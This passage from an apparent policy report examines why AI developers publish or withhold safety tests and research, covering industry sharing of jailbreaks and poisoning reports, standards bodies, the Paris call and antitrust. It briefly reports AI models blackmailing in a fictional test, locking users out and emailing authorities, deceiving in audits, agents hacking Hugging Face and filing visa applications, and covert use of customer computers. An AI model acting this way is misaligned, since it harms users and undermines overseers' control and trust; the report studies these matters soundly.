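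For the four developers with no published tests, most of the missing tests are public and cheap to run. xAI tested Grok with WMDP, a free set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Any company that can train a leading model can afford to run this test. METR's research tasks take more computing time, but they are also public, and the cost should be small for a company of xAI's size.

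A model that lacks these tests isn't necessarily more dangerous. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C- for current harms, an area that includes independent safety tests and real incidents, while Meta received a D- and xAI an F. The lower grades were partly due to Meta's record on child safety and reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. In the first Petri trial, Google's and xAI's models were among the worst for deception, so the results don't show a simple divide between American and Chinese models.

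A developer that publishes no tests may still have run some, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. DeepSeek might run WMDP on every model and keep the scores to itself. xAI adapted Petri, and DeepSeek might do the same without reporting it. These comparisons show what developers are willing to publish, which sets only a lower limit on what they use. A company can also report a test that had no influence on any decision.

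### Why free tests go unused

The cost of running simple tests can't explain much of the gap. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. It presented the score as a measure of capability and drew no conclusion about risk. So Z.ai had the staff and computing power to run a relevant test, but either chose not to present it as a safety test or saw no reason to.

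Cost matters more when a test needs human participants. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without help from AI. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI has not reported one since GPT-5. None of the nine companies reported one for the model in the table. Publishing a trial's design would save other developers little, because they would still have to recruit and supervise participants.

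Developers may also abandon safety practices that are easy to copy if following them slows development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Any competitor could easily have copied the wording of those promises, but keeping them could have meant losing months to rivals.

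A shortage of safety staff may explain some cases, but the evidence is mixed. The institute's experts saw no sign of a substantial safety team at xAI, yet xAI is the competitor known to have adapted Petri. This fits the argument that free tools help most where safety staff are scarce. But the experts credited Z.ai and Alibaba with dedicated safety teams, and neither company published any danger tests. Petri also still takes staff time, since Anthropic advises users to write detailed scenarios and check a sample of transcripts by hand.

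Tests are generally easier to transfer from one model to another than tools like Gemma Scope, so difficulty in transferring them explains less about whether developers adopt them. A developer can give WMDP's questions to any language model. Petri, which uses one model to audit another, is slightly harder to transfer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the auditor, it made at least one faulty tool call in about 30% of transcripts and confused itself with the model under test in about 10%. A developer using its own model as the auditor might have similar trouble, though it could pay for access to another model.

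Disbelief in the risk could plausibly explain Mistral's behavior. The experts found that its leaders consistently played down the dangers of advanced AI and sometimes dismissed them. A developer with that view has no reason to run a test for bioweapons knowledge, even a free one. But public statements may not reflect what a company's leaders believe, and a company that wants lighter regulation also has a motive to play down the danger.

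How a developer releases its models also affects how useful some free safeguards are. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let people download many of their models and run them on their own computers. These users can leave out any separate classifier, so the developer gains less from adding one. But this is a poor reason not to test. If anything, a developer should be more careful about dangerous abilities in a model that it can't withdraw.

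Customers might reward developers that publish good safety results. OpenAI and Anthropic believed that cross-testing would help businesses choose between models, according to VentureBeat, but their belief isn't evidence that businesses choose this way. Z.ai's treatment of CyberGym suggests that a high score is more useful for advertising a model's skill. If so, developers will readily publish results from free tests that make a model look capable, but will have much less reason to publish results that make it look dangerous.

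Legal duties probably explain part of the difference between American and Chinese developers. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, some of which have yet to take effect, require large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. China requires developers to assess the security of public AI services and gives detailed guidance on how to do it. However, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule there that covers the most extreme risks or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists abilities such as helping to make weapons, deceiving people and self-replication. Chinese developers may therefore be putting their effort into the tests their regulators already ask for, and might start publishing tests for dangerous abilities fairly quickly if a national rule required it.

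## What safety research do developers keep private, and why?

Competitors can use a safety technique for free only if its inventor releases it. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have released RLHF, constitutional AI and Petri, but all three also do safety work that outsiders never see.

### What staff and reporters have described

The fullest account is *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The author looked for developers' publication policies, collected press reports and public remarks by staff, and questioned several current and former employees. The author is confident that leading developers keep some safety research private, but is much less confident about why, and thinks innocent reasons may be enough to explain it.

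Accounts of OpenAI vary the most. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and that most of the safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both could be right if most of the unpublished work concerns safeguards against practical risks, which are also the methods other developers could use soonest.

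Gao added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that getting papers approved had become harder over the years, especially those that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

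In late 2023, an Anthropic researcher said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. In 2025, another said researchers there were generally free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These accounts sound better than those of OpenAI, but both researchers worked at Anthropic, while several of OpenAI's critics had left the company and could speak more freely.

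### DeepMind's embargo

The evidence on Google DeepMind comes mainly from a Financial Times article of 1 April 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead. DeepMind could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing.

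According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind completely blocked some papers, including ones that contained sensitive information about Gemini or made it look bad in comparisons. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Protecting Google's lead doesn't obviously explain the latter decision, but a company that publicises a rival's flaws may expect the rival to do the same.

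The embargo applied to strategic papers in general, so it doesn't show how much safety research DeepMind withheld. But a technique for making models more reliable could easily count as strategic, and a comparison of Gemini's safety with a competitor's could be embarrassing. Six months is also a long delay in this field. Six months after Anthropic first released its Petri software, xAI published results from its own adapted version.

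Google was also slow to publish safety information about a product already in use. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that Google had promised at an international summit to publicly report its models' abilities and risks. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later.

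Counting published papers provides some evidence, but it can't show what a company has left unpublished. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, so much of the neglect may be common to the whole field. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests looking for withholding by tracking how each developer's output of safety papers changes relative to its other papers. But a fall might mean only that the developer was doing less safety research.

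Developers were still releasing substantial safety work in 2026. For example, Anthropic published the design of its cheaper classifiers and the software behind its automated researchers.

### Effort, advantage and embarrassment

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that ordinary obstacles probably explain most unpublished safety work. A good paper takes time, and a team busy preparing the next model may never write one. Much useful work also consists of small engineering improvements that nobody considers worth a paper, even if they add up to a better safeguard. Short, informal research notes would let developers share some of this work with little effort.

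Commercial advantage is a more troubling motive. A company might want business customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or might expect stricter laws and want to be the first to comply. It might also discover a safety technique that works but is too expensive to run, and keep it private so that people don't ask why it isn't using it. Competitors and others would then lose the chance to make the technique cheaper.

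One reader of the essay doubted that customers would pay for protection against catastrophe. The reader's reason was that a customer that picks a slightly more dangerous supplier bears only a tiny share of the added risk to humanity, just as a company bears only a tiny share of the harm from its greenhouse gas emissions. The author replied that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap. For example, if a model secretly uses a customer's computers for its own tasks, the customer pays for the computing time, and the behaviour is also a warning sign of something worse. The reader agreed with this example. Developers therefore seem to have more commercial reason to keep a technique secret when it also fixes problems that customers notice.

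Developers have another reason for secrecy when safety research also improves capabilities, as RLHF did. Another commenter on the essay suggested that this is why developers are reluctant to publish work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Keeping such work private may slow competitors, but it slows AI progress less if the developer that invented it keeps using it.

Bad publicity can also discourage openness. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. It also reported that when Claude had been told to take initiative and discovered serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and police. One commenter on the essay recalled many news articles vilifying Claude and thought the press was punishing Anthropic for being the only company to publish such research. Another thought Anthropic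 had presented Claude's reports to the authorities as a desirable feature, but a third pointed out that Anthropic had called such behaviour one of the "more concerning extremes" in its report.

These are readers' impressions of the coverage, and they don't show that Anthropic lost customers. Anthropic kept publishing unflattering results, including those from Petri. But a cautious executive at another company could reasonably conclude that people will blame a company for a problem if it is the only one to publish it. One commenter suggested testing several companies' models at once, as Anthropic later did in Petri's first trial.

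### Legal exposure and the FTC

A published test result might also help a regulator or someone suing the developer. In a recent example of legal pressure, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 14 October 2026, it sent them demands for information more than 50 pages long, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies.

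The demands followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and others later disclosed similar incidents. This sequence could give the impression that the companies got into trouble by being open.

Disclosure probably didn't trigger the investigation. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, who said the FTC had taken early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure. Infobae, drawing on Reuters, traces the investigation to incidents reported since July. Both accounts could be true if the FTC was already looking at AI companies and the incidents gave it more to investigate. The disclosures very likely shaped the October demands, in which the FTC asks about incidents. Either way, the companies were disclosing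 real intrusions and other harm to outsiders, which is different from publishing a safety technique or the results of a fictional test.

The investigation could still make developers more cautious. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC is also investigating METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents, so outside testers may worry about legal costs too. By early November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company.

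Disclosure did lead directly to government action in another case that October. Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The White House's AI task force responded by requiring all AI companies to report and repair such incidents, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The task force did not say how it would enforce this. If it punishes late reports more than the incidents, companies will have more reason to disclose them.

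Keeping a test result private does little to protect a developer from an investigator who can demand internal documents. A developer worried about legal liability may therefore avoid running the test or writing down the result, which is worse for safety than not publishing it. Hiding a known danger can also be expensive. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes how General Motors knew that faulty ignition switches could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags, but took about ten years to recall the cars. The company paid $625 million in compensation for 399 claims, including 124 deaths, and forfeited another $900 million to the US government.

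### Who pays and who benefits

A developer pays the whole cost of inventing a safety technique, but if it publishes the technique, much of the benefit goes to competitors. Suppose a technique costs *c* to invent and is worth *v* to the inventor as a user. Keeping it secret brings an additional competitive advantage, *e*. Publishing gives up that advantage but brings other gains, *g*, such as a better reputation. The inventor's profit is

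*v* + *e* − *c* if it keeps the technique secret, and

*v* + *g* − *c* if it publishes.

Once the technique exists, the inventor does better by publishing only if *g* is larger than *e*. The cost of invention doesn't affect this choice, but it does affect whether the developer starts the research.

Suppose a safety technique costs $20 million to develop and is worth $12 million to its developer whether or not it is published. Keeping it secret brings the developer another $10 million, while publishing it brings another $4 million. The developer makes $2 million if it keeps the technique secret and loses $4 million if it publishes, so it develops the technique and keeps it secret. If four competitors would each have gained $8 million from using the technique, secrecy costs them $32 million in total.

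If the developer were forced to publish, it would expect to lose $4 million and would never begin the research, so nobody would have the technique. *On closed-door AI safety research* raises a similar worry about laws that require publication, and adds that developers might relabel safety research as capabilities research to avoid those laws.

A $7 million reward for publishing would work better in this example, because the developer would then make $3 million by publishing and $2 million by keeping the secret. The essay suggests tax breaks for published research that demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests. But a government would have to set the reward without knowing the developer's costs, and would sometimes pay for research that the developer would have published anyway.

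Several things can make *g* larger than it first appears. Publishing builds a reputation for competence and helps with recruitment, since many researchers want their work to be public and need papers to advance their careers. A former DeepMind scientist complained to the Financial Times that the company now cared more about products than about publishing results for the public good. Publishing can also protect the inventor from its competitors' mistakes. If one company's AI causes a scandal, customers may lose trust in AI generally, and regulators may restrict every developer.

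Keeping safety research private can have benefits. A developer that can't copy its competitors has to build its own safety team, which may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. Paying for that team also leaves less money for making AI more powerful. But these benefits depend on the developer hiring a safety team, and a careless developer may not. Secrecy also makes research less productive, because teams repeat one another's work and have fewer results to build on. Anthropic's automated researchers made less progress on sycophancy when they lost access to a survey of earlier studies.

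Developers usually gain most from secrecy when a technique improves their product, so they have the most reason to hide the methods that would spread most easily. OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF in 2017, when it had little commercial value. A company that invented something equally useful now would have more to lose by publishing it.

### Self-driving cars

Companies developing autonomous vehicles rarely share crash data, and Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the industry to find out why. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes their finding that interviewees saw safety knowledge more as a private competitive edge than as something to share for the public good. One called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market.

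The interviewees also worried that a dataset would reveal more than the crashes in it, because the way a company collects, stores and labels its data can show a competitor how its models work. An AI developer might have the same worry about releasing the examples it uses to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Secrecy also wastes effort. One interviewee described autonomous cars from different companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over.

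The comparison with driverless cars probably exaggerates how much safety research AI developers withhold today. A company must show that its driverless cars are safe before it can put them on the road, so better safety knowledge can help it launch sooner. Chatbot developers have faced no comparable barrier, and customers can't easily tell which company best protects against rare disasters. But if governments start to require proof of safety before a model's release, knowing how to produce that proof quickly will become commercially valuable. Stricter regulation could therefore increase both investment in safety research and the temptation to keep it secret.

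### When withholding is reasonable

Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on a model that people already use. Research into how models work internally can also reveal ways to make them more capable. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that a brief delay in publishing alarming but preliminary findings may be justified, since a false alarm could make people less likely to believe a real one.

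Publishing tests creates a different problem, because it can make them less useful. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and answers. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a 200-question safety test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to half the questions. It will get all 100 of those right and about 60 of the other 100, for a score of about 80%. The developer could easily mistake the extra 20 percentage points for progress on safety.

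Published research can also affect a model in ways other than giving it answers to memorise. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly will learn to do the same. He proposes filtering such material out of the training data. He doesn't want people who are pessimistic about AI to stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts that their silence would make much difference among trillions of other words. His reasoning probably applies to most safety papers too, so self-fulfilling misalignment is a weak argument for keeping them private.

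A test's designers can limit the damage from publishing it by releasing only its method and a few sample questions. Other developers can then write their own questions, although this saves them less than reusing the full test would, and they can't compare scores directly. Petri avoids part of the problem by generating a new conversation each time, but a model might still learn to recognise its published scenarios or general style.

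### Graded release

Sandhaus and colleagues recommend a tiered system for autonomous vehicles, in which companies share knowledge essential to safety but may keep insights into competitive design private. AI developers could publish low-risk practices and share riskier material with fewer people. Cybersecurity companies often work this way, discussing general practices in public and the details in closed groups.

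The table sketches how this could apply to different kinds of safety work.

| Material | Who could receive it | Main risk of wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures for assessing risk, arranging audits and reporting incidents | Everyone | Very little |
| Test methods and sample questions | Everyone | Models may learn to recognise the test |
| The full set of test questions | Trusted testers and selected developers | Answers may enter training data |
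| Training methods that also improve capabilities | Selected developers, under agreed limits | Competitors may use them to move faster |
| Working attacks on released models | Developers whose models are vulnerable | Attackers may use them |

Confidential sharing also reduces the risk of bad publicity. In a reply to a reader of *On closed-door AI safety research*, its author suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let it show competitors research on existential risk that they would not want it to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, offers a channel for such sharing.

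Graded release deals with hazards better than with competition. Sharing an attack only with a small, trusted group can keep it from criminals, but the other companies in that group are the main threat to a developer's commercial lead. A developer that wants to protect its lead may therefore share its attacks and incident reports but withhold the training methods its competitors want most.

Someone also has to decide which material is too dangerous to publish. If the developer decides alone, it can call an embarrassing result hazardous, and outsiders can't check. The essay proposes letting independent auditors see all of a developer's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. They could check whether the developer had good reasons for withholding research, without making it public. The auditors would need enough expertise to recognise important results, and the developer would have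 to show them work it might prefer to hide.

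## What do industry information-sharing bodies exchange?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, lets competing AI developers exchange safety information in confidence. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They mainly warn one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous abilities, which helps each defend its own products. There is little public evidence that they exchange methods for training a model to behave well.

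### The 2025 agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its mandate was to develop good practices for the industry, advance safety research, and set up trusted, secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's members took until March 2025 to agree on terms for sharing information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had also tried the simpler approach of helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected.

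All the members signed the agreement, which is voluntary and covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern".

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A developer that receives a competitor's list of jailbreaks can try them on its own model the same day without paying people to discover them, though it still has to fix any weaknesses it finds.

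Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can tell one another who is attacking, how, and what technical traces the attackers leave. Cybersecurity companies routinely exchange this kind of information.

Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously. If one developer finds that its newest model has such an ability, the others have reason to test for it in their next models. They could also learn from the warning that the ability is achievable, so sharing this category of information carries some risk of capability spillover.

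The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits members to nine uses of shared information, all tied to safety or security. They include detecting threats, improving safeguards, designing evaluations and doing safety research. A member may also use the information in training, for example by generating artificial data to fix a known weakness. But engineers who have read about a competitor's discovery can't forget it when they next work on an ordinary product, and it's hard to see how the Forum would detect a breach.

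### What members say they have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data about dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. In May, the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its member companies.

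Outsiders can't check any of this because the exchanges are confidential and the Forum has described the agreement without publishing its text. Its accounts don't include how many vulnerabilities members reported, how quickly recipients fixed them, or whether all six companies contributed, so some may only read what others report. These accounts also leave out the Forum's funding, so readers can't use them to judge how much the Forum depends on particular members.

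There are good reasons to keep the details private, since a list of working jailbreaks would help criminals. The Forum also argues that companies will share less if they fear regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from the reports that laws may require after a serious incident. In its slides for a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum states that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

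These reasons don't justify withholding summary statistics. The Forum could publish the number of vulnerabilities exchanged each year, the number of members that reported at least one, and the typical time to a fix without helping an attacker. Its claim that sharing has improved safety is plausible, but the companies themselves set up the Forum, and outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were large.

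### The effect on alignment costs

Attack reports reduce the work of finding out how a safeguard fails, which can be extensive. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A competitor building a similar safeguard could test it with the attacks they devised and avoid repeating part of that work.

The guidance on dual-use prompts might also reduce the ongoing problem of over-refusal. With a good shared set of borderline questions about biology or hacking, each member could refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more of the dangerous ones. The Forum hasn't reported whether this has happened.

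The agreement has no category for methods of training a model to behave well. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" might include some, but the Forum doesn't define it, and it could equally refer to procedures for handling suspicious accounts. The permitted-use rules let a member train its model with information it receives, but they don't require members to reveal their training methods. A member that invented a cheaper way to make models honest could apparently keep it secret without breaking the agreement.

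A confidential channel could still let companies share some research they would otherwise withhold. For example, Google DeepMind reportedly chose not to publish weaknesses in OpenAI's models, but it could have used the Forum to tell OpenAI about them privately. Neither company has said whether DeepMind did so.

### Letting in other developers

In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models. It also wanted to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May it was still working on the expansion and had not named any participating companies.

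A newcomer would probably gain more than the existing members. Suppose each of the six members has a 20% chance of discovering a particular jailbreak in a given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them discovers it is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.

If the discoverer always tells the rest, each member's chance of knowing about the jailbreak rises from 20% to 74%. A seventh company with the same chance of finding it would raise this to 79%. The six existing members would gain five percentage points each, while the newcomer would gain 59. Real gains are likely to be smaller, because companies probably look for similar jailbreaks and some jailbreaks work on only one model. But members deciding whether to admit a competitor still stand to gain less than it does, and they also have to trust it with their own weaknesses.

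### Using the Forum to stop copying

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to exchange information to detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The companies were concerned about competitors, particularly in China, that violate the terms of service by collecting answers from American models. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

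The companies have a security argument for preventing copying. A copy may reproduce much of a model's ability without its safeguards, so somebody could use it for tasks the original would refuse. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. If the risk of misuse is serious, preventing copying protects the public as well as the companies.

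American developers also have a financial stake. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs them billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed person cited by Hindustan Times. Cheaper copies could take their customers while they are still paying for the data centres behind the original models. The companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, so both the commercial loss and the danger are hard to judge.

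A company that warns its competitors about an account sending an enormous number of systematic requests may be protecting public safety, its profits or both. The 2025 agreement limits members to safety and security uses, but this rule does little to separate the motives when blocking the account serves both. It isn't public whether members exchange this information under that agreement or a separate arrangement.

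This work makes building a capable model more expensive for the Chinese developers without lowering their alignment tax, and it gives them less reason to trust the Forum. DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused of copying their models, is unlikely to report its own vulnerabilities to a body that helps those companies detect copying. Even the American companies share less about distillation than they would like, because they are unsure what competition law allows.

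### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a body to set safety standards. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, publicly proposed one in July 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the three companies were already in talks when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

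*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the three companies are planning a body that would write standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Most of the details come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information. The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

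FINRA's authority depends on supervision by a government agency. Most American brokers have to belong to FINRA by law, which can fine or expel them. The AI companies' version would have no government supervision, and it is unclear from the reports what it could do to a developer that ignored its standards. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, October 2026) discusses a separate document from the White House and leading AI companies that also relies on voluntary self-regulation.

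The three companies had not decided whether the Authority would only write standards or also test models. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of The Information's report, adds that the US government's testing centre may lack the money and technical capacity to test the most advanced models, which is a reason for the Authority to test them itself. But its founders would then be paying for tests of their own products, and competitors might hesitate to hand over an unreleased model.

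The reports also don't establish whether Meta, xAI or a small developer could become members, or whether they would have a vote on the standards. If the Authority published its tests, a developer left out of the drafting could still use them instead of designing its own. That developer could also face requirements that suit much larger companies.

As of 4 December 2026, no reliable outlet had reported that the Authority had opened, though some websites describe it as already operating. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The Authority's name was still tentative when the plan became public.

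### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety, known as the Paris call, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Unlike the Forum's agreement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes a promise by its signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository open to the public. The repository could include methods for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

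If the signatories build the repository, a small developer could take a test from it and compare its own results with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. That would save some development and adaptation costs, especially if the repository held working software. But the declaration only lists what the repository "could" contain, and each signatory can withhold findings it considers too sensitive.

The commitment on incidents is weaker. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, including between companies, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This doesn't commit anyone to reporting a particular incident by a particular date.

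The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so the lists may have changed again.

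Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Amazon and xAI are also missing from both lists, so only three of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and BetaKit noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

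Mistral's signature may be the most useful for judging whether the call has any effect, because the French company had published no tests for dangerous abilities when the Future of Life Institute graded it earlier in 2026. If it now publishes some in the agreed format, the call will have changed what at least one reluctant developer discloses.

### Who gets access

The Forum's members can get information that other developers can't, but outsiders have some alternatives. One is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia announced in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), it has more than 100 members, who are supposed to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Mistral, Hugging Face and Microsoft belong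 to it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can get | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large American companies | Attack reports, threat information and warnings about dangerous abilities | Operating |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 100 vetted companies | Tools for safety and cyber defence | Operating, with hundreds of applicants waiting |
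| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not settled | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Planned |
| Paris call repository | Everyone | Test methods, tools and non-sensitive results | Promised |

The Alliance has more members than the Forum, but it isn't clear how much they share. When a questioner at a conference suggested that the Alliance was only symbolic, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy pointed to the number of companies involved, which doesn't show that any of them has given a competitor a useful tool. He also acknowledged that some would ask whether sharing was best for their business.

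The Forum also releases some work publicly. Business Standard's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which should help developers decide which weaknesses to fix first. A small developer can use the framework, but it won't receive the collection of jailbreaks that members can test against their own models, and it may have only a few people to look for jailbreaks itself.

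Attack reports would help developers of open-weight models most before release, because a developer can't force people who have already downloaded a model to install a fix. By contrast, a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter as soon as it hears about a jailbreak. Releasing open-weight models doesn't exclude a company from the Forum, since members OpenAI, Google and Meta have all done so. Mistral and the Chinese developers, however, don't get the members' warnings.

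The four Forum members received the four highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the five lower-graded developers were not members. Membership may not have caused the difference, because the companies that joined may have cared more about safety to begin with. Either way, confidential sharing mostly reaches developers that already do substantial safety work, while the case for lowering alignment costs depends largely on reaching those that don't.

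## Does competition law allow developers to share safety work?

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) allows most sharing of safety techniques. It is much more likely to prohibit agreements between developers to slow down. In public debate, people often call both "safety coordination", which makes sharing look legally riskier than it is.

### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits those that restrain trade. If two chatbot companies agree to hold back their next models for three months, their customers have to keep using older models, and neither company risks losing customers to the other.

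Felstead explains that courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Agreeing to exchange commercially sensitive information, such as planned prices or release dates, can also be illegal because it helps companies stop competing.

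A court might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. One of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision arguably stops courts from excusing conduct that harms competition because it has other benefits. Developers could still argue that joint safety work gives customers better products, but they can't assume a judge will accept a restriction because it might prevent a catastrophe.

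The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce US competition law. State attorneys general, businesses and customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most of the cases. A company can therefore face a lawsuit even if the government has no objection to what it did.

### From publishing a method to delaying a release

The table gives rough ratings for four kinds of cooperation. The actual risk depends on the details of each arrangement.

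| What developers do | Likely treatment under US law | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a method for everyone | No agreement, so Section 1 has little to apply to | Very low |
| Exchange attack data in confidence | Rule of reason | Low if the data is purely technical |
| Agree on common tests | Rule of reason | Low to moderate, depending on how they use the tests |
| Agree to delay releases | Possibly illegal per se | High |

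Most of the sharing that lowers alignment costs belongs in the first row. OpenAI published its RLHF papers, and Anthropic published its classifier designs and Petri, without needing competitors to promise anything in return. Publication also helps competitors compete, while antitrust law is meant to prevent conduct that reduces competition.

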